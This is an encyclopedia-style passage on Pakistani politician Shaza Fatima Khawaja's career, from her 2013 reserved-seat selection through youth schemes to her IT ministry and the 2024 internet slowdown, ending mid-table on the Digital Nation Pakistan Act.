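# Shaza Fatima Khawaja: political career and public offices

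## From university teaching to the National Assembly, 2013–2018

Shaza Fatima Khawaja is a Pakistani politician of the Pakistan Muslim League (Nawaz), or PML-N, the party of Nawaz Sharif and Shehbaz Sharif. She has been Federal Minister for Information Technology and Telecommunication since 27 February 2025, when the Cabinet Division (2025) announced her appointment. She still held the post on 1 December 2026, when she briefed a Senate committee, according to Radio Pakistan's *Cybersecurity measures essential to economic stability* (2026).

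She has been a Member of the National Assembly (MNA), the lower house of Pakistan's parliament, since June 2013. *Ms. Shaza Fatima Khawaja*, the official profile from her ministry (MoITT), lists three consecutive terms. These followed the general elections of 2013, 2018 and 2024, and each time she took a seat reserved for women rather than one elected by a constituency.

### How a reserved seat is filled

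Of the assembly's 336 seats, 60 are for women and 10 for non-Muslims, according to *A constitutional moment*, an essay from the Pakistani policy institute SDPI. Voters do not vote separately for the women's seats. Under Article 51 of the constitution, quoted in International IDEA's *Constitutional quota details*, each province is a single constituency for these seats, and parties share them according to how many general seats (the ordinary single-member constituencies) each has won there. An independent winner who joins a party within three days of the official publication of the results counts towards that party's total.

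The names come from a priority list that each party ranks and files before the election. The Election Commission works down the list until the party has its full share. To avoid running out, parties may add as many spare names as they think necessary, as the Election Commission of Pakistan (2019) reminded them before a provincial election. *Dilemmas of Representation* (Khan and Naqvi, 2020), a study of Pakistan's women legislators, describes a further step in which the party's members on general seats vote for the women. That does not match Article 51, which provides for party lists but no such vote.

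The Election Commission of Pakistan (2024) published the calculation for Punjab after the 2024 election. Punjab had 32 women's seats, and the parties entitled to a share of them held 137 general seats, so a party needed 4.28 general seats (137 divided by 32) for each women's seat. The PML-N had won 67 general seats and five independents had joined it, which made 72. Dividing 72 by 4.28 gives 16.82, and the Commission awarded the party 17 women's seats.

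| Party | General seats, with independents who joined | Share | Women's seats awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PML-N | 72 | 16.82 | 17 |
| Sunni Ittehad Council | 50 | not given | decision pending |
| Pakistan Peoples Party Parliamentarians | 7 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Pakistan Muslim League | 4 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Istehkam-e-Pakistan Party | 3 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Pakistan Muslim League (Zia) | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |

These awards fit a largest-remainder rule. Each party first receives the whole number in its share, and the remaining seats go to the parties with the largest fractions. The Sunni Ittehad Council's 50 general seats give it a share of 11.68. With that included, the whole numbers add up to 28, leaving four seats. The four largest fractions are 0.93, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.68, so the Peoples Party, with a share of 1.64, just misses the second seat that ordinary rounding would have given it. The 2013 results point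 to the same rule. The Election Commission of Pakistan's *Seats Reserved for Women*, the full list for that year, shows two parties tied at 0.49 for Punjab's last seat, which the Commission left to a draw of lots.

Khawaja was one of the 17 in 2024. After the Commission refused the Sunni Ittehad Council its share and the PML-N's Punjab list ran out, the Commission asked the party to nominate women for nine more seats, according to Dawn's *ECP seeks PML-N’s nominations for women reserved seats in NA*. The PML-N had run out of names in Punjab once before, in 2013, which is how Khawaja first entered parliament.

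### Education and teaching

She was then 25 and teaching at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where she had studied after Lahore Grammar School. LUMS's *Celebrating Alumna Shaza Khawaja’s Appointment as Minister of IT and Telecom* (2024) dates her BSc to 2010. She had then gone to the University of Warwick in England for a master's degree.

Sources disagree about the subject of Khawaja's master's degree. *The new face of PML-N*, Hira Azmat's interview with her in The Friday Times in October 2014, gives it as an MA in political science. *Educated, qualified women enter NA, thanks to PML-N* (Tariq Butt, 2013) gives it as a master's in international relations. Her ministry says the degree is from Warwick but doesn't name the subject. It also says she taught both political science and international relations at LUMS, which may explain the confusion. Political science is slightly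 more likely, because Azmat interviewed her.

Butt's dates for Khawaja's teaching at LUMS, 2006 to 2010, are almost certainly wrong. If she was 25 in 2013, as Azmat reported, she would have started lecturing at about 18. At a dinner that LUMS gave for her in May 2024, she said she had joined the university in 2006, come back as a teaching assistant, risen to the faculty and taught until 2018. The years 2006 to 2010 were therefore her time as an undergraduate, and somebody seems to have mistaken the dates of her degree for those of her teaching.

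Other accounts date her faculty post from 2012 to 2018, which matches MoITT's figure of six years. Those dates mean she kept the job throughout her first term in parliament. In 2014 Azmat described teaching political science to undergraduates as Khawaja's "day job" when she was not on the floor of the assembly.

### The 2013 selection

Before the general election of 11 May 2013, the PML-N gave the Election Commission 23 names for its women's seats. The party then won more general seats than it had predicted, and Butt reported that many winning independents also joined it. Dawn's *Women minority seats allotted* put the PML-N's share at 31 women's seats from Punjab, eight more than it had names for. The rules did not let the party add names at that stage, so the Commission opened a new round of nominations for the empty seats.

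The Election Commission of Pakistan (2013) set a very short timetable for the round, with public notice on 28 May, filing of papers on 29 May only, and scrutiny of candidates on 30 May. On 31 May it issued a revised timetable that raised the number of vacancies from eight to nine. The ninth was added because the party's 129 general seats in Punjab gave it a share of 31.57 in the final calculation, which the Commission rounded up to 32.

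The change also explains a discrepancy in the reporting. Butt wrote of nine additional women but described only eight. The Election Commission of Pakistan did not declare the ninth, Shakila Khalid Luqman Chaudhary, elected until 24 June, in its notice *Seats reserved for women in the National Assembly of Pakistan* (2013). Khawaja is listed thirtieth among the 35 women elected from Punjab, after all 23 of the party's original nominees.

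She told Azmat that she had applied as she would for any other job, by sending in a résumé, and that her father would have been disappointed if she had not tried. She barely made the 5 p.m. deadline at the election office. She thought she was applying for a seat in Punjab's provincial assembly, and learned in front of a row of television cameras that it was in the National Assembly. She later learned from a newspaper that her application had been successful.

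The Commission's timetable gives this story some support. Candidates had a single day to file, and the same notice covered seven women's seats in the Punjab Assembly, where the PML-N's list had also run out. A hurried applicant could easily have confused the two assemblies. The timetable doesn't explain why the party picked her.

Khawaja is the niece of Khawaja Asif, a senior PML-N politician from Sialkot, and as a child she canvassed for him there in every election campaign. Azmat wrote that many saw her selection as "naked nepotism" and mentioned internet memes about it. iKNOW Politics' *Move tarnishes parties' image* (2013), which summarises an article of 9 June that year, accused the big parties more broadly of giving reserved seats to the wives, daughters and other relatives of leading figures while passing over women who worked at the grass roots. A former PML-N MNA, speaking anonymously,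 said there that she had lost her place because no senior party figure had recommended her.

A PML-N source told Butt that the party had put the additional names through "an intense scanning" and had given particular weight to degrees. The women Butt described partly support this. Besides Khawaja, they included a clinical psychologist, the principal of a nursing school in Sialkot, and a manager at the conservation group WWF-Pakistan who had a degree from King's College London. Given that list, the charge that every PML-N seat went to a relative or a favourite seems too sweeping. But the list also included the wife of Nawaz Sharif's adviser on foreign affairs, so a candidate could easily be both well educated and well connected.

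Khawaja was better qualified on paper than most newcomers of her age, and neither Azmat nor Butt reported that her uncle had asked for the seat on her behalf. But the party chose in private from whoever managed to apply within a day, which favours people who already move in party circles. Her degrees made her a defensible choice, but they don't show that an equally qualified outsider would have had the same chance, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument.

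The suspicion was common enough that Khan and Naqvi asked women legislators about it. They surveyed 200 women who sat in Pakistan's national and provincial legislatures between 2013 and 2018, of whom 176 held reserved seats. Among the women on reserved seats, 77 per cent attributed their success to long service as party workers and 36 per cent to professional accomplishments, the explanation closest to Khawaja's remarks about résumés. Only 27 per cent accepted that they owed their place to standing in for male relatives. These are the women's own explanations, and few politicians would volunteer the last one. Khan and Naqvi add that men in Pakistan also tend to enter politics with help from their families.

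In these years Khawaja was also described as the youngest MNA in Pakistan's history. Azmat opened the interview with this claim and, in the same sentence, reported Khawaja's caution that poor record-keeping may make it impossible to be certain. *Making history* (Mohmand, 2013) reported in May that Aisha Gulalai, a member of the same assembly from Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), was the youngest MNA ever nominated on a women's seat.

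The age limit makes records for the youngest member nearly meaningless. The Election Commission of Pakistan's *The Conduct of General Elections Order, 2002* (2002) set the minimum age for the assembly at 25, and Gulalai had been too young to stand in 2008, according to Mohmand. Only exact birth dates could show which of the members who entered at 25 was youngest. Khawaja was certainly among the youngest members possible, but the evidence doesn't establish that she was the youngest.

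### The first term

By October 2014 she was working outside the chamber on the Young Parliamentarians Forum, the Prime Minister's Youth Programme, and draft legislation that included a bill against torture. Azmat mentioned the bill only briefly, without naming its sponsor or describing Khawaja's part in it. The bill is a sign of what interested her, but that is too little evidence to count it as a legislative achievement.

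The Young Parliamentarians Forum is a cross-party group for MNAs aged 40 and under, which the Pakistani research organisation PILDAT helped to set up in the previous assembly. It was meant to develop "young leadership across party lines" and train new members in making law, according to PILDAT's *Young Parliamentarians Forum constituted for the 13th National Assembly*. Sources differ on which office Khawaja held in it. Her ministry's profile lists her as general secretary, but when she became a special assistant to the prime minister in 2022, the government's Press Information Department called her a former vice president of the forum in *Shaza Fatima Khawaja assumes charge of Special Assistant to Prime Minister* (2022).

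The only account written while she held the office supports the first version. In August 2016, Pakistan's parliamentary training institute, PIPS, ran a conference for young legislators from seven South Asian countries. PIPS's *International Delegates Hail 1st SAARC Young Parliamentarians’ Conference* (2016) lists her as the forum's secretary general and as moderator of a plenary session on a youth charter for the region. The press office gave no dates, so she may have been vice president at some other time.

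The Prime Minister's Youth Programme was a group of federal schemes, begun in 2013, that offered young people loans, laptops, training and internships. Azmat said only that Khawaja was "involved" in it. MoITT calls her chief coordinator of the prime minister's skills development programme, which trained young people for jobs in demand at home and abroad, but gives no dates. The 2014 interview suggests that she held the post during her first term, though no record from those years confirms the title. Two smaller roles in the profile are equally uncertain: convener of the parliamentary friendship group with Azerbaijan and governor of the federal school examinations board.

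She also criticised her own party in public, which was less common for a new member on a reserved seat. She told Azmat that the PML-N was badly organised internally, spread information poorly, and was less skilled with the media than a governing party should be. Despite its large majority, the party was losing the public argument, and she hoped to help change that. The PTI was then holding a long sit-in in Islamabad. Her offices were closed, and she had spent much of the time teasing PTI supporters on social media.

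Members like her found it particularly hard to be heard. The women whom Khan and Naqvi interviewed and surveyed complained that colleagues ignored them in party meetings and in debate because they had no constituency and had never fought a campaign. An appointment from the prime minister was one way around this, and Khawaja received hers late in the term. On 11 October 2017, Prime Minister Shahid Khaqan Abbasi named her one of 11 parliamentary secretaries, members of parliament who assist a ministry and rank below its ministers. Dawn's *Three NA panel heads, two state ministers and 11 parliamentary secretaries appointed* (2017) gives her portfolio as commerce. PakVoter's profile gives it as commerce and textile, which matches the title of the minister she assisted, Pervaiz Malik.

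A parliamentary secretary's main duty is to answer questions in the assembly when ministers are away, and the post comes with an office, staff and a car. It was her first formal role in government, and she held it for less than eight months, until the assembly's term ended on 31 May 2018. The Express Tribune named her and Khawaja Asif at the time among the relatives who had sat in that assembly together. The PML-N nominated her again that summer.

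## Re-election and the youth affairs office, 2018–2023

In 2013 the PML-N had picked Khawaja in a one-day round of late applications. For the general election of July 2018 it put her on its main list, which ranked 27 women for the National Assembly and was signed by Shehbaz Sharif, by then the party president. Khawaja Asif had "managed to get tickets" for both his wife, Musarrat, and his niece, according to Dawn's *For PML-N, only family seems to matter* (2018). The list also included the wife, daughter and niece of a former deputy speaker, and the wife of Pervaiz Malik, the commerce minister whom Khawaja had assisted.

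The people who awarded the party's women's tickets had probably changed since 2013. One applicant told Dawn that Anusha Rehman, a former IT minister, had been the "sole authority" on the tickets that year. In 2018 the party dropped Rehman herself, and unnamed sources said that Maryam Nawaz, Nawaz Sharif's daughter, now had a larger say. Khawaja kept her place, which could be explained by her uncle's influence or by her five years in the house and her post as a parliamentary secretary.

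On 12 June, women who had worked for the party for decades protested angrily against the list outside its office in Model Town, Lahore. One told Dawn that she had been with the PML-N for 32 years and that the leadership had ignored workers who had gone to jail for the party. Marriyum Aurangzeb, the former information minister, who was fourth on the list and whose mother was first, promised that the party would redress their grievances. The protest resumed the next day, and some activists then boycotted Maryam Nawaz's own campaign in Lahore, the Daily Times reported. The protesters whom Dawn quoted did not single out Khawaja. Women in the PTI were protesting against their own party's list in the same week.

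The PTI won the election and took 28 of the 60 women's seats, while the PML-N took 16, according to Dawn's count that August. Fifteen of the PML-N's 16 women came from Punjab, where the party had filled 32 women's seats in 2013. The candidates ranked eleventh and fifteenth on its list got in, and the one ranked eighteenth did not. Khawaja must therefore have ranked fifteenth or higher, unless someone above her withdrew. She would have lost her seat if the party had left her near the bottom of the list, where she was in 2013.

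In January 2022 she sponsored a constitutional amendment on Article 24-A with two party colleagues, one of whom, Khurram Dastgir Khan, introduced it, according to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Bulletin of the Assembly* (2022). Little else is on record about her committee work, questions or bills in opposition.

### Special assistant for youth affairs

Imran Khan lost a vote of no confidence in April 2022, and Shehbaz Sharif became prime minister at the head of a coalition. On 13 May he appointed Khawaja Special Assistant to the Prime Minister (SAPM) on Youth Affairs, with the status of a Minister of State.

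The status gave her a junior minister's rank but no ministry. Her portfolio was the youth affairs wing of the Prime Minister's Office and, through it, the Prime Minister's Youth Programme, the group of schemes she had worked on in her first term. She could propose terms, chair meetings and announce schemes, but other bodies held the money and handled most of the delivery. The Higher Education Commission, the federal body for universities, ran the laptop scheme, and commercial banks made the loans. In May 2023, two months before the first laptops went out, she was still discussing how to pay for them with the finance minister, Ishaq Dar, according to the event log of the Prime Minister's Youth Programme (2024).

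Provinces had their own youth schemes, so she also chaired a new forum to coordinate them with the federal government. At the forum's first meeting in June 2022, she said that the laptop scheme would return and that a youth portal and a policy to create 2 million jobs would follow, according to PILDAT's *Youth Monitor* (2022).

Much of this revived earlier PML-N programmes. The Express Tribune's *Govt revives laptop, easy loan schemes for youth* (2022) reported Khawaja's accusation that the PTI government had copied those programmes under the name Kamyab Jawan ("successful youth") and halted most of them. The laptop scheme did stop after the PTI took power in 2018, but lending continued. In ARY News' *Loans of over Rs22bn disbursed among youth*, Usman Dar, who held her post under the PTI, put lending under Kamyab Jawan at more than Rs 22 billion.

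### The laptop scheme

Khawaja announced the laptop scheme's return on 15 July 2022. According to the Press Information Department's *One Hundred Thousand laptops will be distributed* (2022), half the laptops would go to women, and the number for Balochistan, a large, poor province in the south-west, would double. A later increase took Balochistan's quota from 14 to 18 per cent, so the doubling had probably raised it from 7 to 14 per cent.

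The Higher Education Commission limited the offer to students at public universities and chose among them on merit. According to Eduvision, 652,155 students at 143 universities had applied by the deadline of 20 June 2023, more than six for each laptop. The first ceremony took place in Islamabad on 7 July, almost a year after the announcement. Shehbaz Sharif then handed out laptops in Peshawar, Multan, Sialkot, Karachi and Gwadar before the end of the month.

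Laptop distribution was unfinished when the government left in August, and it is unclear how many students had received one by then. The University of Sargodha's *UoS Host Laptop Distribution Ceremony to Empower Students* (2023) records just 25 laptops on 5 August, and the National University of Medical Sciences was still giving out its 89 in late October. Rana Mashhood Ahmed Khan, who took over the youth programme in March 2024, later counted 100,000 laptops, 58,000 of them for women, in The Express Tribune's *PM announces 100,000 free laptops for students*. These were probably the batch that Khawaja launched, because Khan gave a total of 600,000 since the scheme began, and the first two phases account for 500,000. If so, Khan was wrong to date them all to 2024, and the government eventually met both the target and the women's quota, though an unknown part of the delivery came after Khawaja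 had left.

The scheme was expensive for a country short of foreign currency. ProPakistani put the cost at Rs 10.8 billion, or $460 a laptop, with about 91 per cent of it in foreign exchange. When Khawaja promoted the scheme in December 2022, Pakistan's reserves barely covered a month of imports, as Aaj English TV noted in *100,000 high achievers to get laptops this year, says PM’s aide* (2022).

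Mohsin Ali, a computer scientist in Lahore, told The News International in *Booster schemes?* (2023) that laptops could raise computer literacy but could not replace teachers, laboratories and libraries. He added that much of Pakistan had no decent internet access, and that a laptop without it merely lost value. Hasnat (2023), in *Education revolution or political gimmick?*, called the laptop scheme a way to win political support while many schools lacked blackboards and proper classrooms.

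Sharif had answered such critics in February. "I am giving laptops, not Kalashnikov," he said, arguing that the earlier machines had let young people study and earn a living during the pandemic. He also answered an old accusation that the laptops were bribes by promising to award them "on merit, not on recommendation", according to Aaj English TV's *I am giving laptops to youth, not Kalashnikov, says PM Shehbaz*. The pandemic is a good reason to think laptops are useful, and selection by the Higher Education Commission weakens the bribery charge. But he had no answer on internet access, and people were likely to call it campaigning when a prime minister handed out laptops in six cities in the last weeks before an election season.

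### The business and agriculture loans

The loan scheme was Khawaja's largest project in these years. By July 2022, rumours were circulating that the government had suspended the old scheme. She denied this and said the government was only changing the scheme's structure, but the new version did not open until Sharif launched it on 24 January 2023. The Press Information Department's *Prime Minister Muhammad Shehbaz Sharif inaugurated Prime Minister’s Youth Business and Agricultural* (2023) sets out its terms.

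Pakistani residents aged 21 to 45 could apply for the loans, and the minimum age was 18 for information technology businesses. Women had a quota of 25 per cent. Farmers could borrow for the first time, and banks offered an Islamic version. Loans up to Rs 0.5 million carried no interest. The rate was 5 per cent on loans above that and up to Rs 1.5 million, and 7 per cent on larger loans, up to a maximum of Rs 7.5 million.

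A loan of Rs 1 million fell in the 5 per cent band, so simple interest came to Rs 50,000 a year. If the borrower repaid nothing until the end of eight years, the interest would total Rs 400,000. Repaying Rs 125,000 of the principal each year would reduce that to Rs 225,000, because interest would be charged on a smaller balance each year. The borrower also had to contribute a tenth of the project's cost, or about Rs 111,000 for a loan of this size.

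The loans were very cheap. Pakistan's key interest rate stood at a record 21 per cent in June 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *Rs22b given under PM's loan scheme since Jan, says aide* (2023). At that rate, a Rs 1 million loan would cost Rs 210,000 a year in interest, Rs 160,000 more than under the scheme. Someone had to cover the difference, and the government described the loans as subsidised. Interest also rose sharply between bands, from nothing on a loan of exactly Rs 0.5 million to about Rs 25,000 a year on one slightly larger.

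Khawaja aimed to lend Rs 30 billion to about 40,000 young people by June 2023, with half of the money going to agriculture, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *PMYP to disburse Rs. 30 billion among about 40,000 young entrepreneurs* (2023). She reported Rs 800 million in loans in late February, and the government's annual economic survey put lending at Rs 6.97 billion to 15,502 borrowers by March. Lending had reached only Rs 22 billion by mid-June, so the scheme almost certainly missed its deadline. On 26 July, about a month late, she said that it had lent Rs 30 billion, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Loans of 30b distributed in five months; SAPM* (2023). This was still quick, since the scheme had lent almost nothing by early February.

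The central bank's own count makes her figure believable. State Bank of Pakistan's *Prime Minister's Youth Business & Agriculture Loan Scheme* (2023) covers all of 2023, including the months after she left office:

| Size of loan | Interest | Loans made in 2023 | Amount lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Rs 0.5 million | None | 84,159 | Rs 11.8 billion |
| Rs 0.5 million to 1.5 million | 5% | 4,609 | Rs 5.7 billion |
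| Rs 1.5 million to 7.5 million | 7% | 19,045 | Rs 48.8 billion |
| All loans | | 107,813 | Rs 66.3 billion |

More than half of the year's lending therefore came after her July announcement. Agriculture received 49 per cent of the money, just under the half she had promised. Most borrowers took small interest-free loans, averaging about Rs 140,000, but the top band accounted for 74 per cent of the money and 18 per cent of the loans. The State Bank did not break the figures down by sex, so they do not show whether women received their quarter.

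Shehbaz Sharif said at a ceremony in February 2023 that borrowers under the youth loan scheme had repaid about 99 per cent of what they owed, and that this disproved the banks' fears about lending to individuals (Express Tribune, *Govt to distribute 100,000 laptops to youth across Pakistan*, 2023). That figure must refer to earlier lending, because the new scheme was a month old. A bank president at the ceremony gave similar repayment rates for two older schemes, one for self-employment and one for farmers.

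The new loans performed well at first. At the end of 2023, only 51 of them, worth Rs 27.8 million, were non-performing, meaning that the borrowers had fallen well behind on payments. These loans made up 0.05 per cent of the money outstanding, but loans this new have had little time to fail. By June 2025, the non-performing share in the top band had risen to about 0.5 per cent, based on figures in the State Bank of Pakistan's *Prime Minister's Youth Business & Agriculture Loan Scheme* (2025). This is still low and fits Sharif's claim reasonably well, although the share of bad loans is a different measure from the recovery rate.

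### Skills, jobs and the Digital Youth Hub

Khawaja had fewer results to report on training and employment. In July 2022 she promised to train 100,000 young people, and in December she said the courses would cover conventional trades as well as IT, with certificates for workers who went abroad. The government set aside Rs 5 billion for skills in its June 2023 budget, but the budget took effect in July, about six weeks before the government left office, so little of the money can have paid for training during her tenure. When she spoke about skills that August, she cited the allocation but did not say how many people had been trained.

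The employment policy was even more ambitious. She chaired the first meeting of the prime minister's task force on 7 July 2022, with the aim of creating more than 2 million jobs a year, according to the Press Information Department's *First Task Force session on National Youth Employment Policy* (2022). She estimated that almost 2 million students were graduating each year, so the goal amounted to a job for every graduate. She planned weekly meetings and asked members for ideas on the obstacles they had raised. In December, she was still describing the policy as something the government would prepare. When she and Sharif listed the programme's achievements in the summer of 2023, they talked about loans and laptops but did not mention jobs.

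The youth portal took longer than a year. On 3 August 2023 Sharif launched it as the Digital Youth Hub, a website and mobile application that brought together the government's laptop, scholarship and loan schemes. According to Associated Press of Pakistan's *PM launches Digital Youth Hub as a one-stop guide on youth initiatives*, Khawaja called it the culmination of Sharif's work for young people. Sharif told the same audience that the government had set aside Rs 80 billion for youth schemes, which was an exaggeration. The Express Tribune's *Large sum to go to youth betterment* (2023) had reported in June that the Rs 80 billion covered nine of the prime minister's projects, including solar power for farm wells.

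The Hub had hardly any time to produce results under her. Sharif launched a Digital Youth Hub again in March 2025, with a stronger emphasis on connecting users to jobs, according to Arab News' *Pakistan PM launches ‘Digital Youth Hub’ to enhance employment, educational opportunities* (2025). The programme's later count of more than 800,000 registered users refers to the relaunched Hub.

On 9 August 2023, the president dissolved the National Assembly on Sharif's advice. Anwaar-ul-Haq Kakar took office as caretaker prime minister on 14 August, and Khawaja's term as special assistant ended with Sharif's government.

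## Minister of State for IT and Telecommunication, March 2024 to early 2025

Khawaja returned to the National Assembly on 29 February 2024 as one of the PML-N's 17 women from Punjab, and Shehbaz Sharif became prime minister again a few days later. She was the only woman among the 19 people he proposed for his cabinet, according to ProPakistani's *Shaza Fatima Khawaja Appointed As The New IT Minister* (2024). She took the oath on 11 March. Sharif gave her the information technology and telecommunication portfolio on 12 March, and she took charge at the ministry that day, according to the Press Information Department's *Ms. Shaza Fatima Khawaja Assumes Charge as Minister of State for IT* (2024).

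A Minister of State often works under a Federal Minister, but Khawaja had nobody above her except the prime minister. Sharif's order gave her the whole portfolio, which had been vacant since the caretaker minister, Umar Saif, left on 4 March. Anusha Rehman had run the ministry at the same junior rank for most of the PML-N's 2013–2018 government. The Express Tribune's *Slow internet issue sparks heated exchange between Sharmila Farooqi, IT minister* (2025) mistakenly calls Syed Aminul Haque the federal IT minister. Haque had left that post in August 2023 and by then chaired the assembly's IT committee.

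The software industry welcomed her appointment. According to ProPakistani, Zohaib Khan, chairman of the Pakistan Software Houses Association (P@SHA), said she had already raised the industry's problems with the central bank and the tax authority while she was a special assistant. Within five months, the association accused the government of a "digital siege".

### The ministry and the telecom regulator

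The IT ministry makes policy for software, telecoms and digital government, and separate bodies do much of the work. The National Telecommunication Corporation runs phone and data services for the federal government and the armed forces. The Universal Service Fund uses a 1.5 per cent levy on telecom operators' revenue to pay for networks in neglected areas. Ignite, a technology fund that operators also finance, supports research and start-up centres. The National Information Technology Board builds systems for government departments, and the Pakistan Software Export Board promotes the country's software firms.

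Khawaja had less direct control over the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), which regulates phone and internet companies. She could ask it for explanations and had to defend it in public, but she could not simply give it orders. The PTA fines operators for poor service and blocks online content on orders from the government or the courts. *PTA admits setting up firewall to manage social media* (Bhutta, 2024) reports that its chairman told MPs it was bound to carry out the federal cabinet's directives. According to the National Assembly of Pakistan, when an MNA raised slow internet speeds in the assembly in December 2024, the Cabinet Division's parliamentary secretary answered, although Khawaja had a bill to introduce at the same sitting.

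### The slowdown of August 2024

From about the end of July 2024, internet users across Pakistan had trouble sending or downloading pictures and files on WhatsApp, and web pages loaded slowly. On 15 August, the outage-tracking site Downdetector received an unusually high number of complaints about WhatsApp, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. That day, the top civil servant at Khawaja's ministry told senators that only mobile data was affected, but Dawn reported slow browsing on broadband too.

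Internet providers said speeds had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, temporarily marked Pakistani developers as "Unavailable", according to the International Trade Administration's *Pakistan Internet Disruptions*, a US government note for businesses. P@SHA estimated that losses would reach $300 million and said foreign clients feared for their data. It did not explain the figure, which looks high. The International Trade Administration puts Pakistan's whole IT services market at about $3.5 billion, so $300 million would be roughly a month's business. The PTA counted losses of Rs 300 million, or about $1.1 million, but that covered telecom companies, not IT firms.

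Many people blamed the disruption on a national firewall that the government was rumoured to be installing. After a Senate committee meeting on 15 August, Khawaja confirmed that the government was upgrading its "web management system". According to Dawn, this was the first official acknowledgement of the work. She called it a routine exercise that critics had "blown out of proportion", and said the state had a right to protect itself from cyberattacks. She had asked the PTA for a report on the disruption.

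Three days later she held a press conference and denied "under oath" that the government had shut down or slowed the internet. She said many people had turned to virtual private networks (VPNs) because a few services on certain apps had stopped downloading, and that the VPNs had strained the network for a few days. Dawn's *Reports suggesting internet being throttled by govt ‘completely false’* (2024) also reports that she urged citizens to "speak responsibly" about the internet because careless talk could deter investors and hurt freelancers.

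#### Could VPNs have slowed the network?

A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another server, often abroad, so the local network cannot easily see or block the sites they visit. Many Pakistanis already used one to reach X, formerly Twitter, which the authorities had restricted since 17 February 2024.

Khawaja gave her fullest account of the effect of VPN use in Arab News' *Pakistan IT minister says government neither slowed nor shut down Internet* (2024). She said most of what Pakistanis watch or download comes from caches, which are copies of popular material on servers inside the country. A VPN user, she said, bypasses those copies and fetches the same material from abroad, which puts more load on the international links.

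VPN use can increase international traffic by bypassing local caches, and a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose local caches supply 70 of every 100 units of traffic and the other 30 come from abroad. If a tenth of users move all their traffic to foreign VPN servers, 7 of the 70 cached units must also cross the international cables, which raises foreign traffic from 30 units to 37, or by nearly a quarter. If one of seven equal cables also fails, each of the other six carries about 44 per cent more than before. Only cables with plenty of spare capacity could handle that increase.

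Even so, VPNs cannot explain how the trouble began. Khawaja herself said people turned to them because apps had already stopped working. Crowded international links should also have slowed foreign traffic on both broadband and mobile connections, but her ministry had said that only mobile data was affected. She added that VPNs slow the phones that use them, which is often true because the traffic takes a longer route, but this does not slow phones without a VPN.

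Critics questioned Khawaja's explanation of the internet disruptions. Shehzad (2024) reported in *Minister draws flak for 'weird' explanation on internet disruptions* that Farieha Aziz, a digital rights advocate, asked what had caused the surge in VPN use "if not their ban on X" and the WhatsApp failures. Aziz also said that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had found no fault at its end. M Tanveer Nandla, an IT and marketing expert, called Khawaja's statement a confession that something else had gone wrong first.

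Nandla blamed deep packet inspection, in which a filter examines the packets of data that make up internet traffic before letting them through. If the equipment is too slow for the volume of traffic, or engineers have set it up badly, packets queue and speeds fall. Such a filter can treat each app differently, which could explain why some services failed and others did not. Nandla also accused the government of deliberately disrupting connections at random, but offered no evidence of intent.

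#### The regulator's account and the filtering system

On 21 August, the PTA's chairman, Hafeezur Rehman, told the assembly's IT committee that damage to one of the seven submarine cables connected to Pakistan had also disrupted the internet, and that repairs would be finished by 27 August, according to The News' *'Fault in submarine cable' behind internet disruption, PTA chief tells NA panel*. He backed Khawaja's point about VPNs as well. The same day, the PTA told the Lahore High Court that the causes were the damaged cable, an internet company's mistake on 31 July, a cyberattack on 15 August, and heavy VPN use.

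Bhutta wrote that Rehman had admitted installing a firewall, while Dawn wrote that he had dismissed the idea. The News quotes him telling MPs that firewall technology had replaced the old web management system after approval in 2019, and then telling journalists outside that they had invented the word "firewall". The dispute was largely over the name, because he and Khawaja both accepted that the government was upgrading a system for controlling web traffic.

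Khawaja presented it as a defence against cyberattacks, but Rehman told the committee that it followed cabinet directives to control social media as well as to protect national security. That was much closer to what Khawaja's critics were saying.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), which summarises a year-long investigation, later identified the equipment. A Canadian company, Sandvine, supplied the first version in 2018, and technology from China's Geedge Networks replaced it in 2023. The new version can block VPNs and individual websites. Amnesty relied on trade records and leaked data about Geedge, and the Pakistani government did not answer its letters. If these dates are right, the supplier changed before Khawaja took office, though testing may have continued into her term. The Mahbub ul Haq Research Centre's *Internet disruptions Pakistan* reports trial runs of the firewall in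 July and August 2024 and faults in two submarine cables, one more than Rehman had mentioned. It says the trials made the disruption worse.

The slowdown, the cable damage and the filtering upgrade are well established. The filter probably contributed to the slowdown, since the timing fits and inspection is known to cause delays, but the evidence is circumstantial. Some officials at the August hearing insisted that the system was not yet fully in place, and Rehman said that in his opinion an upgrade should not slow the internet, according to Asia News Network's *Amnesty International urges transparency on internet disruptions, surveillance in Pakistan*. It remains unproven that the government slowed the internet deliberately. Khawaja's oath could be true if a badly installed filter had slowed traffic by accident. But VPN use explains at best a small part of the slowdown, and her description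 of the system as routine cybersecurity left out its use in blocking content.

In a later reply to the assembly, Khawaja again attributed slow internet to VPNs and said the PTA had registered 20,437 of them since 2010, Journalism Pakistan reported. The registered users included only 136 freelancers, although the freelancers' association said the slowdown had hurt more than 2.3 million. On 2 January 2025, she told the IT committee that the problem had been temporary and was over, according to ARY News' *No issues of internet slowdown in Pakistan, claims IT Minister* (2025). Sharmila Farooqi, whose Pakistan Peoples Party supported the government, disputed this and said her husband's online business had lost money.

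### The Digital Nation Pakistan law

That committee was also examining Khawaja's main piece of legislation, the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, which she had introduced on 16 December 2024. It considered the bill at four meetings between 17 December and 22 January and approved it despite PTI opposition. The vote was 10 to 6 in most reports and 11 to 6 in the assembly's own statement. Business Recorder's *NA committee passes Digital Nation Pakistan Bill 2024* (2025) includes both counts.

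The full assembly passed it the next day. Members first approved Khawaja's motion to waive a procedural requirement so that they could consider the bill at once, according to the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Bulletin No. 9 of the Assembly* (2025). In the same sitting, which lasted 1 hour and 41 minutes, the assembly also passed contentious changes to the cybercrime law. A Senate committee approved the digital bill by four votes to two on 27 January, CW Pakistan (2025) reported. The Senate then rejected all four amendments from opposition senator Kamran Murtaza, according to Dawn's *Cybercrime law given fangs to bite media*. The president signed the bill on 29 January, 44 days after it was introduced.

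#### Who decides

The text in The Gazette of Pakistan's *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (2025) creates three bodies:

| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
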